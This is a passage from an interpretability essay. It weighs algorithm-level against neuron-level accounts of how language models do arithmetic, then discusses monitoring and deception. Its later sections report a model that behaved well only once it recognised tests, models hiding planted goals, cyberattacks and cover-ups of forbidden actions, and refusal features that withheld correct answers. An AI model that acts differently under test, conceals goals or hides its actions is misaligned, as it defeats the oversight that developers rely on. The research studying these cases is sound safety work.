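| Giving assurance about rare cases | Is there any pair of numbers for which the answer is far off? | Is there any request that would make the model do serious harm? |

### Predicting failures

The Clock algorithm makes no mistakes when executed perfectly, so by itself it predicts no failures. But the circles suggest what kind of mistake to expect. GPT-J's wrong numbers are usually off by exactly 10, and Kantamneni and Tegmark looked for the source of these errors in the neurons that write to the logits. About 700 of these neurons account for 80% of the important neurons' direct effect, and each typically raises and lowers the scores of possible answers in a repeating pattern, often with the same period as its input. Kantamneni and Tegmark also think the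 model's preference for smaller answers explains why it does worse on large numbers.

Somebody who knew all this could predict that GPT-J's answer to a large sum might be 10 too low and that the last digit is probably right. They could not predict which large sums GPT-J will get wrong, or when it will answer with something other than a number. Such answers make up almost half of its mistakes.

Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 prompts that Llama3-8B answered correctly with 50 that it answered incorrectly, to decide between two explanations of its mistakes. One is that too few neurons have rules that fit the prompt. The other is that enough neurons have fitting rules, but some stay inactive when they should be active or promote the right answer too weakly. The results favour the second explanation, because the prompts answered incorrectly had more neurons with fitting rules but slightly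 weaker total support for the right answer.

Anyone who predicted mistakes by counting the rules that fit would therefore get the relationship backwards. The total support for the right answer is a better guide, but we can learn little about any single prompt from a slight difference between two averages. The total also leaves out the support for rival answers. Suppose the neurons give the right answer 18 points and its closest rival 17 on one prompt, but 19 and 20 on another. The model gets the second prompt wrong, even though the right answer has more support there.

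The heuristic account could do better than this, because adding up the neurons' contributions to every possible answer and finding the largest total would predict a particular wrong answer. The geometric account would need an added model of how GPT-J reads the helix, including the errors it makes, to do the same.

### Locating a fault

The best example of locating a fault comes from questions about months. Llama-3.1-8B fails on "twenty months after October". October is the tenth month, so the sum is 30 and the answer is June. Feucht and colleagues took month questions that the model had answered incorrectly and patched the subspace for the sum into ordinary addition prompts. In 63% of these interventions, the model then gave the correct sum. In those cases, it had added correctly and made its mistake later, when it converted the sum into a month.

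The sum may still have been right in the other 37% of cases, because the patch sometimes fails even when the sum is right. Over all month questions, the patch produced the expected sum in a similar share of cases, if we include answers that were 100 too high. The addition therefore seems almost as reliable when the final answer is wrong as it is overall. The model's other mistakes seem to come from the same step. When the number of months to add is at most 12, most mistakes occur where the answer passes the end of the year, as in "two months after December".

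This also narrows down where to look for the fault. The sum appears in layer 18, but Feucht and colleagues could not reliably find the answer's position on a circle of months until layers 22 to 25. They did not study how the model converts the sum to that position, so the cause of the fault is still unknown.

A coarse algorithm helps here because it specifies an intermediate result, such as a sum, that researchers can check. With a list of rules, they must first work out which neurons belong to which step. But once they know that the network fails to convert the sum into a month, the algorithm is too coarse to explain why, and they need to examine the neurons and attention heads that do the conversion.

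Kantamneni and Tegmark also suspect a late step in GPT-J, but they inferred this by trying to rule out a failure to carry, which is weaker evidence than an intervention. They could test it the same way, by copying the helix for the sum from a failed prompt into another prompt and checking whether the right answer comes out. A flawed reading of the helix and weak support for the right answer might even be two descriptions of the same fault, although the two groups found them in different models.

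Researchers have located faults outside arithmetic too. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports preliminary work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which correctly answered all 129 questions in a set where each had two possible answers. When a sentence before the question suggested that the user would do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%. The researchers traced the drop to features that detect harm, which interacted with a refusal feature to keep attention heads from attending to the correct answer. Weakening the refusal feature alone raised accuracy to 93%.

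An accuracy near 50% could mean that the model was guessing, or that the threat worked completely on about half the questions. Either way, the researchers needed to ask the coarse question of whether the model still identifies the right answer, and they also needed a detailed account of which features interact.

*Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes similar work at OpenAI on models that start to give harmful answers after further training. An earlier method compared the model before and after that training and began by selecting the features whose activations had changed most. The advantage of this method is that it can find features that may cause the harmful answers even when nobody knows the steps of the algorithm.

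### Changing behaviour

The geometric account gives researchers a few quantities to adjust. They can steer the model towards any answer by moving the sum's position on the circles. With the heuristic account, they would have to adjust many neurons at once, each of which also affects other sums.

But neither kind of control repairs the model's arithmetic. Correcting a wrong sum by moving it to the right position requires already knowing the right sum. Nikankin and colleagues suggest that better arithmetic may require fundamental changes to training or architecture, rather than adjustments to a finished model's activations. The months are a more promising case for repair because the fault seems to lie in one step.

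Knowing which neurons are involved is most useful for predicting side effects. The same 28 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B compute the sum for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary addition, so retraining them to improve answers about months could make the model worse at the other tasks. Even the two parity neurons affect the answers to many different sums.

Researchers can sometimes change a model's behaviour usefully with much less detail than either account provides. *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* (2025), by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes how Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The rate of misaligned behaviour in its tests had dropped to 0%, but only because the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. When researchers found a direction related to this recognition and subtracted it from the model's activations,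 the rate rose to about 8%. They did this without an algorithm for how the model recognises a test or a list of the neurons involved.

This showed that the original result was misleading but did not establish the true rate, because the subtraction only partly removed the problem.

### Rare cases

Average faithfulness is a poor guide when a few cases matter much more than the rest. Suppose a model handles a million payment requests. In 100 of them, a certain phrase makes it approve a payment that it would otherwise refuse. Description A captures the ordinary decisions perfectly but leaves out the effect of the phrase. Description B includes the phrase but is wrong about 1% of ordinary requests. Suppose also that failing to predict one of the 100 bad approvals costs 1,000 times as much as any other mistake:

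| | Description A | Description B |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes on 999,900 ordinary requests | 0 | 9,999 |
| Mistakes on 100 requests with the phrase | 100 | 0 |
| Average accuracy | 99.99% | 99.00% |
| Total cost | 100,000 | 9,999 |

Description B makes a hundred times as many mistakes as A but is still ten times as useful. A worst-case measure would reveal A's flaw only if the tests included the phrase. If we chose requests at random, we would need about 30,000 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

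Scores based on a model's *loss*, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, have the same weakness. If leaving out a mechanism raises the loss by 5 on one token in 10,000, the average rises by only 0.0005. Similarly, Bushnaq (2024) argues in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that a dictionary that captures only half of a model's features, or even a tenth, might still raise the loss by only a small fraction of a unit.

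A neuron-level account seems more useful for safety, because a rare mechanism must be somewhere among the neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues that researchers can now understand most of them. From preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he and his colleagues at the company Goodfire estimate that about 90% of neurons have one main function and another 7% have two related ones, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. They did not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. If these estimates are right, rule-like neurons are not limited to arithmetic.

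But 3% of a million neurons is 30,000 neurons, and a rare mechanism could be among them. The labels also depend on the text researchers used to find them. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) replies to Goodfire that interpretability was supposed to help people anticipate unexpected behaviour, including on inputs unlike the training data. Goodfire found that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in some models raises the loss by only 2.9%. This shows that most activations matter little on average, but some of those could still decide what the model does with an unusual request.

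We can have a complete and correct list of rules and still not know what they do together. Suppose three neurons each add 1 to the score for approving a payment, and the model approves when the score is above 2.5. One neuron responds to requests that seem to come from staff, another to urgent requests and the third to small amounts. None of these rules looks dangerous alone, but together they approve every small, urgent request that seems to come from staff, whether or not the recipient is genuine.

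We can check all eight combinations of three rules, but 40 rules have about a trillion combinations, and Nikankin and colleagues studied 3,200 neurons for each operation. In arithmetic, researchers can avoid this problem by running the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, but nobody can run a model on every possible request.

With a coarse algorithm, one statement can cover every input. For example, if GPT-J always placed the sum within 18 degrees of its correct position on the circle with period 10, the nearest digit would always be the right one. But researchers would have to show that nothing else in the network ever moves the sum outside that range, and a coarse algorithm leaves out the rare mechanisms that might do so. For assurance, they need a detailed description to find those mechanisms and the coarse one to work out their effects.

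### What AI companies now work on

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on fully understanding a model's mechanisms by breaking it into interpretable parts and describing how they interact. The team has largely moved away from this goal because a full mechanistic account has proved difficult to obtain and it sees more urgent uses for partial ones. It now favours work that can help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with research that describes models' thinking at different levels of abstraction.

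One reason is that reading what a model writes may no longer be enough. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The team also investigates incidents, including cyberattacks by models on real systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions, and these investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" at the time.

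Anthropic already monitors its deployed models with systems built on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Lindsey acknowledges that they are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one such tool. It consists of two copies of the model. One turns a vector of activations into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for rebuilding the vector accurately. When Anthropic used the tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release, it revealed cases where the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its output did not mention this.

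The descriptions are easier to use than 3,200 rules or nine directions, but harder to trust, because nothing in the training directly rewards them for being true. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a blog post, objects that such a tool can invent the thoughts it is supposed to detect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their case studies with independent methods. A monitor that raises false alarms can still be useful if somebody investigates each one. Missed thoughts are a bigger problem, since nobody would know to investigate them.

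Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier. *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* describes nearly complete reverse-engineering as "far out of reach" and recommends measuring progress on concrete tasks instead. The team had spent much of 2024 on dictionaries of features, partly trying to reduce their error without knowing how small it had to be. It learned more from testing whether the dictionaries were useful. For example, it had expected classifiers built from interpretable features to work better on unfamiliar inputs, but they mostly did not.

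One reader of the post objected to the change, arguing that important discoveries usually come from curiosity and that Newton could not have said in advance how mechanics would change the world. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small steps. Work on addition fits either approach, but the second requires evidence that the work helps with something else.

### From arithmetic to deception

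Arithmetic is unusually easy to study because every sum has one right answer, researchers know several algorithms that could produce it, and they can test every pair of small numbers. Deception has no comparable formula. A plan may also develop over thousands of tokens and many actions, whereas Llama answers "18 + 4 =" in one pass.

*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports sceptical responses to Cammarata. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks people can explain less than 0.01% of what goes on inside the best models, and Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's claim little more than a hunch. If Hilton is even roughly right, success in explaining how a model adds is weak evidence that researchers will be able to explain its goals equally well.

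The argument for applying the arithmetic findings to deception is that the methods don't depend on numbers. If researchers can find a variable for "this is a test", they can patch it much as they patch a sum. The withheld answers in Claude 3.5 Haiku and the test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5 are both closer to deception than addition is, and in both cases an intervention changed the behaviour in the expected direction.

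Researchers have also run tests on models with planted goals. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights march 25*, a summary of recent research, describes an experiment in which teams tried to discover the hidden goal of a model trained to conceal it. A team with only ordinary access to the model failed. In a later comparison of eight techniques, searching the training data and analysing the model's features worked best. More recently, AI agents using Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tool did better than other agents at investigating an intentionally misaligned model, and could succeed even without the model's training data.

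These are real tests of usefulness, but a planted goal may be easier to find than one that arises by itself. In the first experiment, the developers taught the model its goal through documents written for that purpose, which gave investigators a clear source to find. An unplanted goal might come from many scattered influences in the training data. The studies also show that researchers can find useful features and directions, but they don't show that a set of neuron-level rules carries out a short algorithm for deception.

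Llama represents months as a circle, but it does month arithmetic by adding ordinary numbers rather than counting forward around that circle. Researchers who find a neat shape or direction for "deception" could wrongly assume that the model uses it, and monitor a representation that plays no part in the model's decision to deceive.
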